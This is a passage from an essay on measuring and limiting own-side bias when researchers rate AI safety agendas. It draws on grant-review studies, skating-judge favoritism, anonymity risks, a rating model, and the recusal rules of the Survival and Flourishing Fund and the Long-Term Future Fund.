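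An allegiance effect can't be converted into rating points, because it measures how patients fared. The bias could well be larger in surveys, because patients' results limit how far an investigator's hopes can move the outcome, and survey respondents face no such limit. Allegiance is also a problem for anyone who relies on raters with no ties to an agenda. Most published results about an agenda come from researchers who believe in it, so an outsider who reads those papers carefully can still absorb the researchers' optimism.

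### How Li separated bias from knowledge

Grant reviewers are a closer comparison for AI safety researchers than ski-jumping judges are. The judges all see the same jump, whereas grant reviewers know some of the work far better than the rest. A high score from a reviewer close to the work might therefore reflect favoritism or an accurate judgment.

*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), a draft of a study published in 2017, estimates both the expertise and the bias of reviewers. It uses data on 93,558 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1992 and 2005, which committees considered at more than 2,000 meetings. All were for the agency's standard research grant, worth $1.7 million on average over three to five years. Committee members score the applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score until the money runs out.

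Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules already barred co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on an application. The study therefore measures how working on the same subject as an applicant affects reviewers, because the rules had already excluded most reviewers with stronger ties.

Li also needed a measure of quality that worked for rejected applications. Applicants for these grants often propose research they have nearly finished, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li matched the title of each application to papers the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received. As a check, Li compared funded and unfunded applications that had the same score but went to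 NIH institutes with different budgets. The two groups had about the same measured quality, so the funding itself didn't seem to be producing the citations.

Many reviewers cite good scientists, who also write good applications, so comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would exaggerate the benefit of having one. To avoid this, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. The two groups had similar publication records, and many people served in both roles at different times, but permanent members had more influence. They typically gave the first assessment of eight to ten applications, against one or two for temporary members, and they attended every discussion. Li could therefore compare two applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, one of whom happened to have been cited by more permanent members.

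The estimated advantage shrank as the comparison became fairer. On average, 21.4% of applications won funding.

| Comparison between applicants at the same meeting | Extra chance of funding for each close permanent reviewer |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.3 percentage points |
| Similar publication and grant records | 1.5 points |
| Also cited by the same number of reviewers | 0.7 points |
| Part of the advantage that Li attributes to bias | 0.5 points |

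Most of the raw advantage did not come from bias. Part of the drop occurs because the lower rows measure only the benefit of having a close reviewer in a stronger seat. Li therefore also compared the same applicant's results at meetings with different numbers of close reviewers, and found that bias added about 0.7 points for each additional close reviewer, still far below 3.3. An AI safety organizer who subtracts the untied average from the tied average without other adjustments could overstate the bias just as badly.

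To get from the third row to the fourth, Li used the fact that bias and knowledge affect good and bad applications differently. A reviewer who simply wants more money for her subfield will help weak and strong applications alike. A reviewer who merely understands the subfield better will help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated the equation

chance of funding = *a* × close + *b* × quality + *c* × (close × quality) + other factors,

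where "close" stands for close reviewers in permanent seats. The coefficient *a* is the help that applicants get regardless of quality, which Li interprets as bias. The coefficient *c* is the committee's extra sensitivity to quality when a close permanent reviewer is present, which Li interprets as expertise.

Bias raised the chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points, or 2.3% of the average chance. Committees were also over 60% more responsive to quality, measured by later citations, when an applicant's close reviewer was permanent and so had real influence. Every 100 later citations went with a 1.09-point higher chance of funding when that reviewer was permanent, compared with 0.67 points when the reviewer was temporary.

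Comparing funding rates for equally good applications would not have been enough to establish bias, because applications close to the reviewers' own work could win more often even if every reviewer were fair. A reviewer who understands a project can vouch for it with confidence, and a committee that funds only the top fifth of applications needs that confidence before it approves one. Something similar may happen when AI safety researchers rate unfamiliar agendas. If an agenda deserves an 8, a respondent who isn't sure whether it is a 4 or an 8 may give it a 6, and only the people who work on it may feel sure enough to give it the 8.

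In the published version, Li also divided the applications into quarters by quality. A close permanent reviewer raised an application's chance of clearing the funding line by nearly two percentage points in the top quarter and had no detectable effect in the bottom quarter. Pure favoritism would have helped the weak applications too. Reviewers may have favored those applications but also known their flaws better, so that the two effects canceled out.

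The bias helped an applicant about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would have. This sounds larger than half a percentage point because committees responded only weakly to quality as Li measured it. Li measured the bias in whole committees' decisions, because the NIH destroys individual scores after each meeting. Bias from one close permanent reviewer improved an application's final score by about a fifth of a percentile. Around 30 reviewers attended a typical meeting. If all of them voted and only the close reviewer's score changed, that score would have had to move by about six percentiles to produce this improvement. It would have moved less if the close reviewer also persuaded others.

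### What removing close reviewers would do

Li simulated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants with close permanent reviewers like everyone else, which removes both the reviewers' favoritism and their extra knowledge. The funding decision would have changed for about 2,500 applications, or 2.7% of the total. The number of funded applicants with close reviewers would have fallen by 4.5%. The funded research as a whole would have produced 2% to 3% fewer publications and citations.

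So the reviewers' knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. The published abstract describes the advantage of expertise as weak. Li's simulation also leaves the committees as they were, so it doesn't estimate who would fill any empty seats or how well they would judge.

Differences between committees mattered more than close reviewers did. At the median committee, one standard deviation more quality raised an application's chance of funding by 6.3%, which fell to 4.7% in the simulation. At the 75th-percentile committee, the figure was 13.3%. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. If AI safety researchers differ as much in judgment as these committees did, choosing raters well may improve a survey more than enforcing rules about their ties.

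Some harms of bias don't appear in the simulation. Li told Jessica Love, a writer for Kellogg Insight, that scientists who expect reviewers to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li adds that a field that seems closed to outsiders may deter newcomers. Citations are also an imperfect standard, because if a large school of thought mostly cites its own members, favoritism toward that school will look like good judgment. Li reduces this problem by comparing applicants cited by equal numbers of reviewers, but a simple count of citations to AI safety agendas would not.

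In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (2024), Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj had the individual scores that Li lacked, from 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, between 2012 and 2018. They measured a reviewer's expertise by how closely the text of a proposal resembled the reviewer's earlier publications, then followed the funded projects for at least five years. Only experts' scores predicted which projects would succeed. Reviewers with papers in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but were no better at predicting success.

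The experts' low scores were accurate, but proposals they scored highly often did much worse than predicted. Some error at the top is unavoidable because a proposal ranked first can only fall, but the same limit applies in reverse at the bottom, where the experts' errors were small. The comparison is weakened by the lack of results for rejected proposals, which means a project that an expert disliked enters the data only if it won funding anyway. Franzoni and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model of which proposals won funding, and the adjustment depends on the model's assumptions.

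Reviewers' taste for novel, risky work didn't seem to explain the overrating. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area, notice mainly the evidence that supports it, or promote it deliberately, but they did not test these explanations. Whatever the cause, the pattern suggests that an interpretability researcher's rating of interpretability deserves more trust if it is a 4 than if it is a 9.

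Reviewers close to the research they rate can also be harsher, as they were in a blinded experiment cited in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo and colleagues, 2016). Blinding may be part of the reason, because reviewers can't favor friends if they don't know whose project they are rating. AI safety researchers usually know who works on the agendas they rate, so closeness is less likely to make them harsher overall.

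Several differences between NIH grant review and AI safety surveys suggest that the bias is larger in the surveys. NIH rules barred applicants' colleagues and co-authors from reviewing, but much of the AI safety field consists of colleagues and co-authors. NIH reviewers also had to discuss the strongest applications with about 30 other scientists before voting, while survey respondents answer alone. Inside knowledge probably also helps less in the surveys. NIH insiders were judging research that was often nearly complete, and its reception became clear within a few years. AI safety respondents are usually guessing how useful an agenda will be much later, against AI systems that don't exist yet. So although Li concluded that expertise slightly outweighs bias in grant review, bias could outweigh expertise in an AI safety survey.

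### A range for AI safety surveys

The grant and ski-jumping figures can be converted into rough rating points, although each is measured against a different kind of variation. The bias Li measured in grant review equals about a quarter of a standard deviation in quality between applications. The ski-jumping bias equals about 70% of a standard deviation in marks for the same jump. Suppose an AI safety survey rates agendas from 1 to 10, the agendas' merit has a standard deviation of two points, and ratings of a single agenda by people with no ties to it also have a standard deviation of two points. The grant bias would then be about half a point and the ski-jumping bias about one and a half points.

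A sensible starting guess for the bias is half a point among respondents who merely work in the area they are rating, though for some of them it may be zero or negative. For employees, founders and grant recipients it is probably nearer one and a half points, because Li's data left out ties as strong as theirs and the football coaches' favoritism grew with what they stood to gain. It could be higher still for a few respondents with a lot at stake. So if interpretability researchers rate their agenda two points higher than equally generous raters with no ties to it, between a quarter and three quarters of that gap is likely to be bias.

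## Recording respondents' ties and estimating the bias from their answers

The bias estimate of 0.5 to 1.5 points is only a starting guess. To replace it with an estimate from the survey's own answers, an organizer needs a record of which respondents have ties to which items. That record is hard to get because respondents overlook many of their ties and prefer not to reveal others.

### What to ask, and when

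The Centre for Effective Altruism's draft definition of a grantmaker's "own organization" is a good model for recording respondents' ties. It was written for the Centre's grantmaking funds and is quoted in a comment under *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a draft for one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund. The definition covers any organization that the grantmaker works or volunteers for, worked for in the past 12 months, or reasonably expects to work for. It also covers any that employs a close relative or partner, that the grantmaker serves as a board member or in a similar advisory role, or in which the grantmaker has a substantial financial interest.

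Survey designers can easily forget to ask where respondents expect to work. A student who hopes to join an organization next year has nearly as much reason to praise it as someone who already works there, and this tie doesn't appear on staff pages.

Because the definition covers organizations, it misses some ties to agendas. A professor whose funding comes from interpretability grants, or who wrote one of the agenda's founding papers, may have no link to any interpretability organization. A survey therefore needs to ask about funding and authorship too. *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* adds personal ties. Fund members should disclose a shared home, a close friendship (around four hours a month together over the past year), or a joint project with at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work at stake. The policy also mentions rivalry, such as when an applicant's organization competes for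 donations with one close to the fund member.

The questionnaire below combines these lists and adds what a survey about agendas needs.

| Tie | What to ask about each item | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Current work | Do you work or volunteer there, or spend at least a fifth of your time on this agenda? | Staff pages, CVs |
| Recent work | Did you do so in the past 12 months? When and why did you stop? | CVs |
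| Expected work | Have you applied for a job there, or do you expect to take one? | Nowhere public |
| Funding | Does a grant from this organization or for this agenda pay for your work? Have you applied for one? Do you share a main funder? | Funders' grant lists |
| Authorship | Have you published on this agenda, or with this organization's staff, in the past five years? | Publication databases |
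| Boards | Do you sit on its board or formally advise it? | Organizations' websites |
| Financial interest | Do you hold shares or options in it? Have you given it a large donation? | Seldom public |
| Close relationships | Does a partner, relative, housemate or close friend work there or depend on it? | Nowhere public |
| Rivalry | Does your own work compete with it for grants, staff or users? | Partly, in grant lists |

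Nobody will answer nine sets of questions about each of 105 research areas, the number on the list that O'Brien and colleagues used. The organizer can instead ask respondents once for their employers, funders, papers and other ties, work out which items these connect them to, and send each respondent the result to correct. The record should include items the respondent doesn't rate, so that the organizer can at least see if insiders who have lost faith in an agenda decline to rate it, which would leave only the enthusiasts in the tied group.

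Recording a tie only as yes or no loses information. The favoritism that Teplitskiy and colleagues found at *PLOS ONE* weakened by a similar amount with each step of distance in the co-authorship network. An organizer who counted only direct co-authors as tied would be comparing them with a group in which milder favoritism is still common. It is safer to record the strength and dates of each tie and merge categories later.

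The best time to ask about ties is at sign-up, before anyone has rated anything. The organizer can then decide whether a borderline tie counts without knowing the person's ratings, and respondents can't hide a tie to protect a rating they have already given. But the questions may remind people to look impartial. A gap of a week or two between the two forms should weaken that effect. An organizer who is still worried could show a random half of respondents their ties again just before they rate, and check whether that half rates the agendas and organizations they have ties to lower than the other half does.

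### How ties go missing

Gertler (2019), in *EA Leaders Forum*, reports a survey of 33 people connected with effective altruism organizations. Its questions included how the movement should divide its resources between causes. The post lists respondents by employer, including six from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute, and counts each person under one organization.

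Readers asked why some organizations were missing from the published list. One of the organizers explained that the invitees had included employees, board members or advisers of several of these organizations, but they either hadn't answered or were listed under another employer. The organizer wondered whether listing every related organization would have been better. An analyst using the published list would treat a respondent who sat on a missing organization's board as having no tie to it. Three of the 33 respondents worked at no effective altruism organization but were large donors or advisers to one or more, so listing them only by employer would have recorded no tie.

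Respondents were no easier to sort by cause than by employer. The organizer said that many of them, perhaps most, worked on more than one cause, and that any breakdown would be fairly subjective. Recording respondents' ties item by item avoids having to assign each person to a single cause.

People also leave ties off forms that ask for them. Gallo, Lemaster and Glisson (2015), in *Frequency and Type of Conflicts of Interest in the Peer Review*, counted conflicts of interest among 94 reviewers on eight panels that judged 282 biomedical grant applications. The reviewers knew the applicants' identities and filled in a form listing seven kinds of conflict. Staff at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which ran the panels, also searched the reviewers' CVs and the applications for matching names and institutions.

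These checks turned up 66 conflicts. The reviewers had reported 23 of them (35%), and the staff found the other 43. Reviewers reported 19 of the 40 collaborations and four of the five miscellaneous conflicts, which included personal connections. They reported none of the 21 cases in which they shared an institution with someone on the application.

Gallo and colleagues couldn't determine why reviewers left so many conflicts unreported. They suggest that reviewers made mistakes, didn't know what counted, thought the risk was too small, or wanted the chance to help a collaborator. Few reviewers can have forgotten where they worked, so many probably didn't see a conflict in sharing an employer with a stranger from another department. A survey should therefore ask for facts, such as every employer since last December, and let the organizer decide which ones count as ties. AI safety organizations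 are much smaller than universities, so respondents will rarely overlook a colleague. They are more likely to leave out a shared funder or an old collaborator.

Searching can also miss conflicts. The staff found no financial conflicts, but the CVs contained little financial information, and Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that some may have existed. Junior reviewers made up 36% of the panels but accounted for 55% of the conflicts, so an organizer who checks only well-known respondents will miss many of them. Public records work best for jobs, grants and papers, but the respondent is often the only source for friendships and job applications.

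Unrecorded ties usually shrink the measured own-rating gap. Suppose 20 people rate an agenda, and the ten with ties to it rate it two points higher than the others do. If only four disclose their ties, the other six are counted as untied and raise the average of that 16-person group by 0.75 points. The measured gap then falls from 2 points to 1.25.

### Anonymity and measurement

Respondents may rate a friend's organization more frankly if nobody can trace the answer, but an organizer who can't connect ratings to ties can't estimate how much those ties bias the ratings. Figure skating had this problem until the International Skating Union ended anonymous judging after the 2015/16 season, so Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, could study individual judges only from the next season onward. They found that judges' favoritism toward skaters from their own country averaged 2.43% of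 the scoring scale in the first two seasons and 1.44% in the last five. It fell in two steps, each around the time the union suspended judges for national bias and tightened its reviews of their marks. Traceable marks may therefore have made judges more careful, although the scoring rules also changed at the time of the first drop.

Removing names from a survey protects respondents less than it once did. Anthropic published anonymized interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had AI agents search the web for the research the scientists described. Twenty-four interviews mentioned a publication, and the agents linked six of them to specific works. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people.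 They masked the names in a sample of interviews that AI models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of these interviews. The people the interviews were based on had all written about themselves online, as have most AI safety researchers.

Free-text answers are the part of a survey most likely to reveal who a respondent is. Someone who describes the main obstacle in their own research area partly reveals their identity, so publishing a summary of the comments is safer than publishing the comments themselves. People can also be identified from their numerical ratings. Wen and Li cite earlier work that identified people in an anonymized set of Netflix film ratings by comparing it with public ratings on another site.

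A list of ties is even more revealing. If each of 50 respondents has ties to three of 30 items, there are 4,060 possible combinations. Colleagues will share some combinations, but most respondents will probably have a unique one. The table compares ways to keep some anonymity in a field of a few hundred people.

| Method | What the organizer can estimate | Who could identify a respondent |
|---|---|---|
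| No record of ties | Nothing about own ratings | Colleagues, from comments or unusual ratings |
| Broad categories, such as company or academia | Differences between sectors | Anyone who knows the invitees, if a category has only one or two people in it |
| A yes/no tie flag on each item | The own-rating gap | Most insiders, if the organizer publishes each person's full set of answers |
| A third party who links ties to ratings | The gap, by kind and strength of tie | The third party, and readers where groups are very small |

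Even broad affiliation categories may identify a respondent. Only one respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues gave government as their main affiliation. Gertler withheld the names of three respondents' employers because the organizations were so small that naming them would probably have identified the person. Broad categories also lack detail, since knowing that someone works at a nonprofit doesn't show which of 30 items they have a tie to.

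With a yes/no flag, respondents tick the items they have a tie to without giving their names. The organizer can then estimate the gap between ratings with and without a tie, though nobody can check the ticks against public records. The main risk is that publishing the data could identify respondents. One precaution is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and release every rating separately, with its flag but no respondent number. However, if someone's whole-number ratings average 6.3, a 9 becomes 2.7 and an 8 becomes 1.7, and anyone can reassemble that person's answers by matching the decimals. Rounding the adjusted ratings to whole points prevents this matching.

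A third party is the best choice for most surveys. A statistician outside AI safety, who takes no money from its funders, could hold the names and ties while the organizer sees only coded ratings. The statistician links the two files, fits the model, returns the results and deletes the key. Respondents have to trust the statistician, who can identify all of them, and the published results can still reveal one person's rating. If ten people give an agenda an average of 7.2 and the nine without ties average 7.0, the totals are 72 and 63, so the one person with ties gave it a 9. A rule against publishing any figure that depends on fewer than five people with ties prevents this, as long as it also covers figures that readers can work out by subtraction.

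Whichever method they use, organizers should state exactly what they will publish, and if anyone can link names to answers, they should promise confidentiality rather than anonymity. When Tianshi Li reported the problem with the interviews, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts released and that redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Respondents who get less protection than they expected may not answer the next survey.

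### The rating model

Once the ties are on record, a simple model separates the own-rating gap from ordinary generosity:

rating = rater's generosity + item's quality + *b* × tie + noise

"Tie" is 1 for an own rating and 0 for any other, and *b* is the own-rating gap in points. "Quality" is how good the raters collectively think the item is, which may differ from how good it really is. Without the tie term, the model goes back to Ronald Fisher's work on crop trials, as MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) explain in *Calibration with confidence*. Liu and Shen fitted the version with the tie term to 206,983 scores from 620 skating judges and found that *b* was 1.73% of the scale.

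The smallest possible survey has two people and two agendas. Ann works on X and Ben works on Y.

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 |

Ann's generosity raises both of her ratings equally, so it disappears when the organizer subtracts one from the other. Her difference, 9 − 6 = 3, equals X's lead in quality plus *b*. Ben's difference, 7 − 8 = −1, equals the same lead minus *b*. Subtracting Ben's difference from Ann's removes the lead:

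2*b* = (9 − 6) − (7 − 8) = 4, so *b* = 2.

Adding the two differences instead removes *b* and shows that X leads Y by one point.

Four ratings are far too few to trust. If Ben had given X an 8, *b* would have been 1.5. Larger surveys do better. Suppose *n* people each have a tie to one of *k* items, with equal numbers tied to each, and everyone rates everything. If the noise has a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of *b* is

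*s* / √(*n*(*k* − 1)/*k*).

With 50 people, ten agendas and noise of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.22 points, which is small enough to distinguish a gap of two points from a gap of one. A separate *b* for each agenda would depend on five tied people and have a standard error of about 0.75. Both standard errors are too low, because they are calculated as if errors were independent, and colleagues tend to influence one another's opinions. Liu and Shen declined to rank individual judges even with a much larger dataset, because the estimates for judges with few appearances were unstable. With less data, a survey organizer has even less reason to publish a *b* for a named person.

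### The overlap a survey needs

Now suppose Ann rates only X and Ben rates only Y. Her 9 and his 8 could be unbiased ratings of two excellent agendas, or the agendas could deserve 7 and 6 and each person could have added two points. If the organizer raises *b* by a point and lowers every item's quality by a point, the model fits the answers equally well. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because every new rating has the same ambiguity. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues came close to this design, since it showed people only areas within their expertise.

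Overlap between raters makes it possible to separate their generosity from the quality of the items they rate. MacKay and colleagues prove that generosity and quality have a unique solution only if linking each rater to every item they rated joins everyone into a single network. If interpretability researchers rate one set of items and evaluations researchers rate a separate set, nobody can tell a generous group from a group with better items.

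A single network of ratings is not enough to estimate *b*. If Ann rates X and Y but Ben rates only Y, the lines connect them, but the organizer can't tell whether Ann's three-point difference between X and Y is unusual. The simplest fix is to have people with different ties rate the same pair of items. In a survey of 30 agendas, each respondent might rate their own, two that everyone rates, and five or six that the organizer picks at random. Respondents need a "don't know" option for unfamiliar agendas, and the organizer should count how often they use it.

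A simulation by MacKay and colleagues suggests how many raters each item needs. Fifteen assessors scored 3,000 objects on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per object, simple averages missed the true value by about ten points. Adjusting for assessors' generosity cut the error to about six points with two or three assessors per object. Simple averaging needed more than six to do as well. Having more than four assessors per object added little. The simulated assessors differed in generosity as much as the objects differed in quality, which makes the adjustment look especially useful. They also had no ties to the objects. Four raters per item is therefore a minimum, and some of them must have no ties to the item.

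The organizer also can't tell from Ann's and Ben's ratings whether they overrated their own agendas or underrated each other's. If each had added one point to their own and taken one off the other's, *b* would still come out as 2. To separate the two, the organizer needs Ann and Ben to rate a third agenda that competes with neither of theirs, and a neutral person to rate all three. Liu and Shen had enough skaters to separate the two effects, and found that judges marked down their compatriots' close rivals by 0.12% of the scale, much less than they favored the compatriots. The true penalty is probably larger, because Liu and Shen could identify rivals only roughly, from the skating order.

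### From the gap to the bias

Even a precise estimate of *b* doesn't separate bias from better knowledge. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), a study of whether reviewers favor papers that cite them, points out that a difference in what raters notice can look like bias. A reviewer quickly notices when a paper wrongly omits their own work, and may mark it down for good reason.

The survey can ask respondents to rate how well they know each item from 1 to 5, and the model can include that rating. If *b* then falls from 2 to 1.2, the other 0.8 points are associated with familiarity. They may be due to attachment rather than better knowledge, because working on an agenda increases both familiarity and attachment. The remaining 1.2 may not all be bias either, since a self-rating is a crude measure of knowledge.

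Comparisons are more informative when people's stakes differ but their knowledge is the same. Current staff can be compared this way with people whose contracts ended within the past year or so, who no longer have the job but still remember what they learned. The questionnaire therefore asks when and why people stopped. If current staff have a gap of 2 points and people whose contracts ended have a gap of 1.2, the difference suggests that at least 0.8 points depended on having the job.

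When respondents change agendas, their ratings from before and after the move can be compared. Suppose Ann moves from X to Y, and her rating of X falls from 9 to 7 while her rating of Y rises from 6 to 8. She probably hasn't become more or less generous overall, so either the move changed her opinion or a change of opinion caused the move. An annual survey can help show which, because it may include a rating from before she started looking for a new job. Moves that people didn't choose, such as those forced by an organization closing, are better evidence of how a move affects ratings.

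A grant changes a researcher's stake on a known date, so a survey can compare ratings from before and after it. The best time for the second rating is just after the funder's decision and before the work begins, when the winner has gained a stake but learned almost nothing new about the agenda. Rejection may change applicants' ratings too, which complicates using rejected applicants as a comparison group. If everyone rates the agenda 6 before applying, and winners then rise to 8 while rejected applicants fall to 5, a comparison made only afterward gives a gap of three points, although the winners' ratings rose by two. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (2020) discusses the same problem in teaching, where students' ratings of an instructor depend partly on the grades they received.

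Some skating competitions set the order of performance by random draw, which can separate judges' strategy from their sincere beliefs. Liu and Shen found that judges favored a compatriot less the later she skated. Taste and familiarity can't explain this, because neither depends on the draw. They conclude that something else, probably strategy, accounts for at least a fifth of the average favoritism. In the second half of competitions, judges also marked down a close rival who skated after their compatriot, but only while the compatriot was still in contention.

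A survey could copy this by choosing half of its respondents at random, telling everyone in advance whether a funder will see their individual ratings, and then showing the funder only that half's ratings. If the gap is larger in that half, some of it is strategic. With 50 respondents, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, and it would miss people who have sincerely convinced themselves that a high rating is right.

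Only later outcomes can show whether tied or untied respondents were right. Danielle Li used citations to study grant review, but they are a poor measure of whether an agenda made AI safer. Organizers could instead ask for the probabilities of events whose outcomes will be known within two years, such as whether an independent team reproduces a method's main result on a much larger model. Suppose tied respondents give such events an average probability of 70%, untied respondents say 40%, and half of them happen. Tied respondents were then 20 points too high and untied respondents 10 points too low, so two thirds of the gap was own-side bias. An agenda can meet all its two-year milestones and still fail to prevent harm, so this tests respondents' judgment of progress better than their judgment of importance. Tied respondents can also work to make their own predictions come true, which is a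 reason to choose events that depend on other people.

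## Recusal and the exclusion of own ratings

Estimating own-side bias requires good records of ties and often a second round of ratings. Many organizers prefer to prevent the bias by not letting people rate their own work. In recusal, a respondent withdraws from judging an item because of a tie, either from the rating alone or from the discussion as well.

### From disclosure to exclusion

The mildest rule lets people rate anything as long as they disclose their ties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did this in his 2025 guide for donors. He listed his own organization, Balsa Research, first, but named Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, as his top choice. Before praising Lightcone, he told readers that he sat on the board of its former umbrella organization, that his writing appears on its site, and that he has long-standing relationships with everyone involved. Readers know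 to discount his opinion, but they can't tell by how much.

A stricter rule lets people with a tie answer questions but not rate. A comment under *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* quotes draft rules from the Centre for Effective Altruism that took this approach to a grantmaker's own organization. Members could not propose a grant to it, vote for one, or argue for one that a colleague had proposed, but they could give neutral information, typically when colleagues asked. The EA Forum's moderators (2025) use a more flexible version. The larger a moderator's conflict, the stronger the case for a colleague to lead on the incident, though the conflicted moderator can usually still contribute.

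Other bodies make reviewers with a conflict of interest leave the room, as the National Institutes of Health did with applicants' colleagues and co-authors. The strictest rule keeps such reviewers off the panel.

A survey has no room to leave, so an organizer has to translate these rules.

| Rule | On a panel | In a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose and rate | The member states the tie and votes | The respondent rates the item, and the organizer reports averages with and without own ratings |
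| Answer questions only | The member supplies facts and the others vote | The respondent writes a factual note, which others read before they rate |
| Leave the room | The member takes no part in that decision | The respondent skips the item and writes nothing about it |
| Be dropped from the panel | The member takes no part in any decision | The organizer invites nobody who has a tie to any item |

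The Centre's draft let members argue against a grant to their own organization, which is sensible in a meeting because someone who speaks against their own interest is usually worth hearing. The rule would not carry over well to a survey, where counting own ratings only when they are low would lower the average. If ten outsiders give an agenda a 7 and its four staff give it 9, 8, 8 and 5, keeping only the 5 lowers the average to 6.8, although most of the staff rated the agenda higher than the outsiders did.

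### Recusal at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which "recommenders" advise the investor Jaan Tallinn on which organizations to support. In its 2021 round, the recommenders declared their conflicts after looking through the applications, then voted on those conflicts at the first meeting. A recommender with a conflict could not direct money to the organization involved, and stayed out of the discussion about it except to answer questions.

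Zvi (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has not changed since then, apart from a preliminary round of evaluation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's general page for its 2026 round has instructions for recommenders on skimming applications and meeting deadlines but no rule on conflicts of interest, so outsiders depend on recommenders' accounts of how conflicts are handled.

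Recusal hurts an applicant's chances less at this fund than it would on most committees. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good additional money would do. The software then gives the recommenders turns to allocate $1,000 where they think it would do the most good, until the money runs out. An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic recommender. Suppose an organization's founder recuses herself and the five remaining recommenders would score it 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4. An ordinary committee might not fund an organization with an average score of 5, but here the recommender who gave it a 9 can fund it alone.

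Published results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Mowshowitz among the three members of the Freedom Track, which recommended $33,000 for his organization, Balsa. The other two tracks recommended nothing for it. If the recusal rule applied, the money must have come from one or both of his colleagues on the track.

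A year later, two leaders of MIRI, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, sat on the six-person Main Track. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), that track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while the three-person Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. MIRI evidently did not need its own leaders' support. The Main Track's low figure may have had little to do with recusal, since the track had recommended nothing for MIRI in 2024, though with different members. Neither announcement lists recusals, so readers can't check who recused themselves from which decisions.

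Averages are more easily distorted when recusals are handled carelessly. The fund combines the recommenders' curves into a simulated extra recommender, which accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. The announcement doesn't explain how the calculation handles a recused member's missing curve. Survey organizers face the same problem with skipped items. If five people rate an agenda 8 and the software records a sixth person's recusal as a zero, the average falls to 6.7.

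Colleagues can draw on a recused member's knowledge only if they have time to ask for it. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender in the 2026 round, complains that recommenders lacked information about particular organizations that professional grantmakers have, and that nobody follows an applicant from year to year. The organizers had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. In a reply, a member of the fund's staff said recommenders had to skim about 200 applications and form opinions on 50. Even if they spent all 30 hours on those 50, each would get 36 minutes. The post's author read no application in full. With so little time to think of questions, recommenders would get limited help from a recused expert who may only answer them.

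### The argument over the Long-Term Future Fund's draft

In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) invited comments on a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, and several readers thought it too lax. The dispute over the draft contains unusually detailed arguments for and against recusal. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund is winding down.

Until then, members had noted their ties in a shared spreadsheet, and their colleagues had decided whether they should sit out the vote. The draft replaced this with fixed categories. Beyond the Centre's rules about a member's own organization, it required recusal only for close family relationships and for romantic or sexual relationships that were ongoing or had ended within the past year. Members could still vote on a grant to a housemate, or to an organization that employed a very close friend, but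 the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant. Ordinary friendship required neither recusal nor disclosure.

Oliver Habryka, a member of the fund, defended this approach in the comments on *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. He argued that usually only one or two members knew enough about a project to assess it, and that these members were also the most likely to have ties to it. Members worked part time, and the full fund could spend at most an hour on any one grant, so an expert couldn't pass on everything they knew. If the expert stepped back, the others would either vote mostly on their trust in the expert or pass up the grant. In Habryka's experience, recused members tended to stop arguing for a grant, and it then became much less likely to happen.

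Habryka also expected strict recusal to create bad incentives. A project that had worked with a grantmaker would lose its best-informed supporter, so projects would do better to keep their distance. Recusal would also penalize grantmakers for getting to know the organizations that most excited them. He thought these harms were hard for donors to see, because donors can object to a grant with a disclosed tie but don't hear about a good grant that was never made because someone was recused.

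Instead of recusal, he favored having the fund look for more references and other outside evidence when a grant's only strong supporter had a conflict of interest. Colleagues could veto a grant that seemed to result from a conflict. He was also open to giving a conflicted member's vote less weight.

One critic replied that recusal has few drawbacks, because the recused member can still supply information while the others vote. The critic added that the others would have to investigate the grant more thoroughly, which Habryka wanted anyway. This critic thought a veto would fail more easily, since it works only if busy colleagues notice the problem. Another commenter objected that the policy achieves nothing if conflicted members still make the decision in practice, and suggested that other members research the application themselves.

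A third critic doubted that people could vote objectively on a housemate or a partner's boss. The critic proposed hiding the final discussion and votes from the recused member, so that colleagues could disagree without offending anyone. Another commenter replied that chief executives often make sound decisions about close colleagues, including decisions to fire them. But a chief executive suffers the consequences of keeping a bad employee, whereas a grantmaker may never find out that a friend's project was a poor choice.

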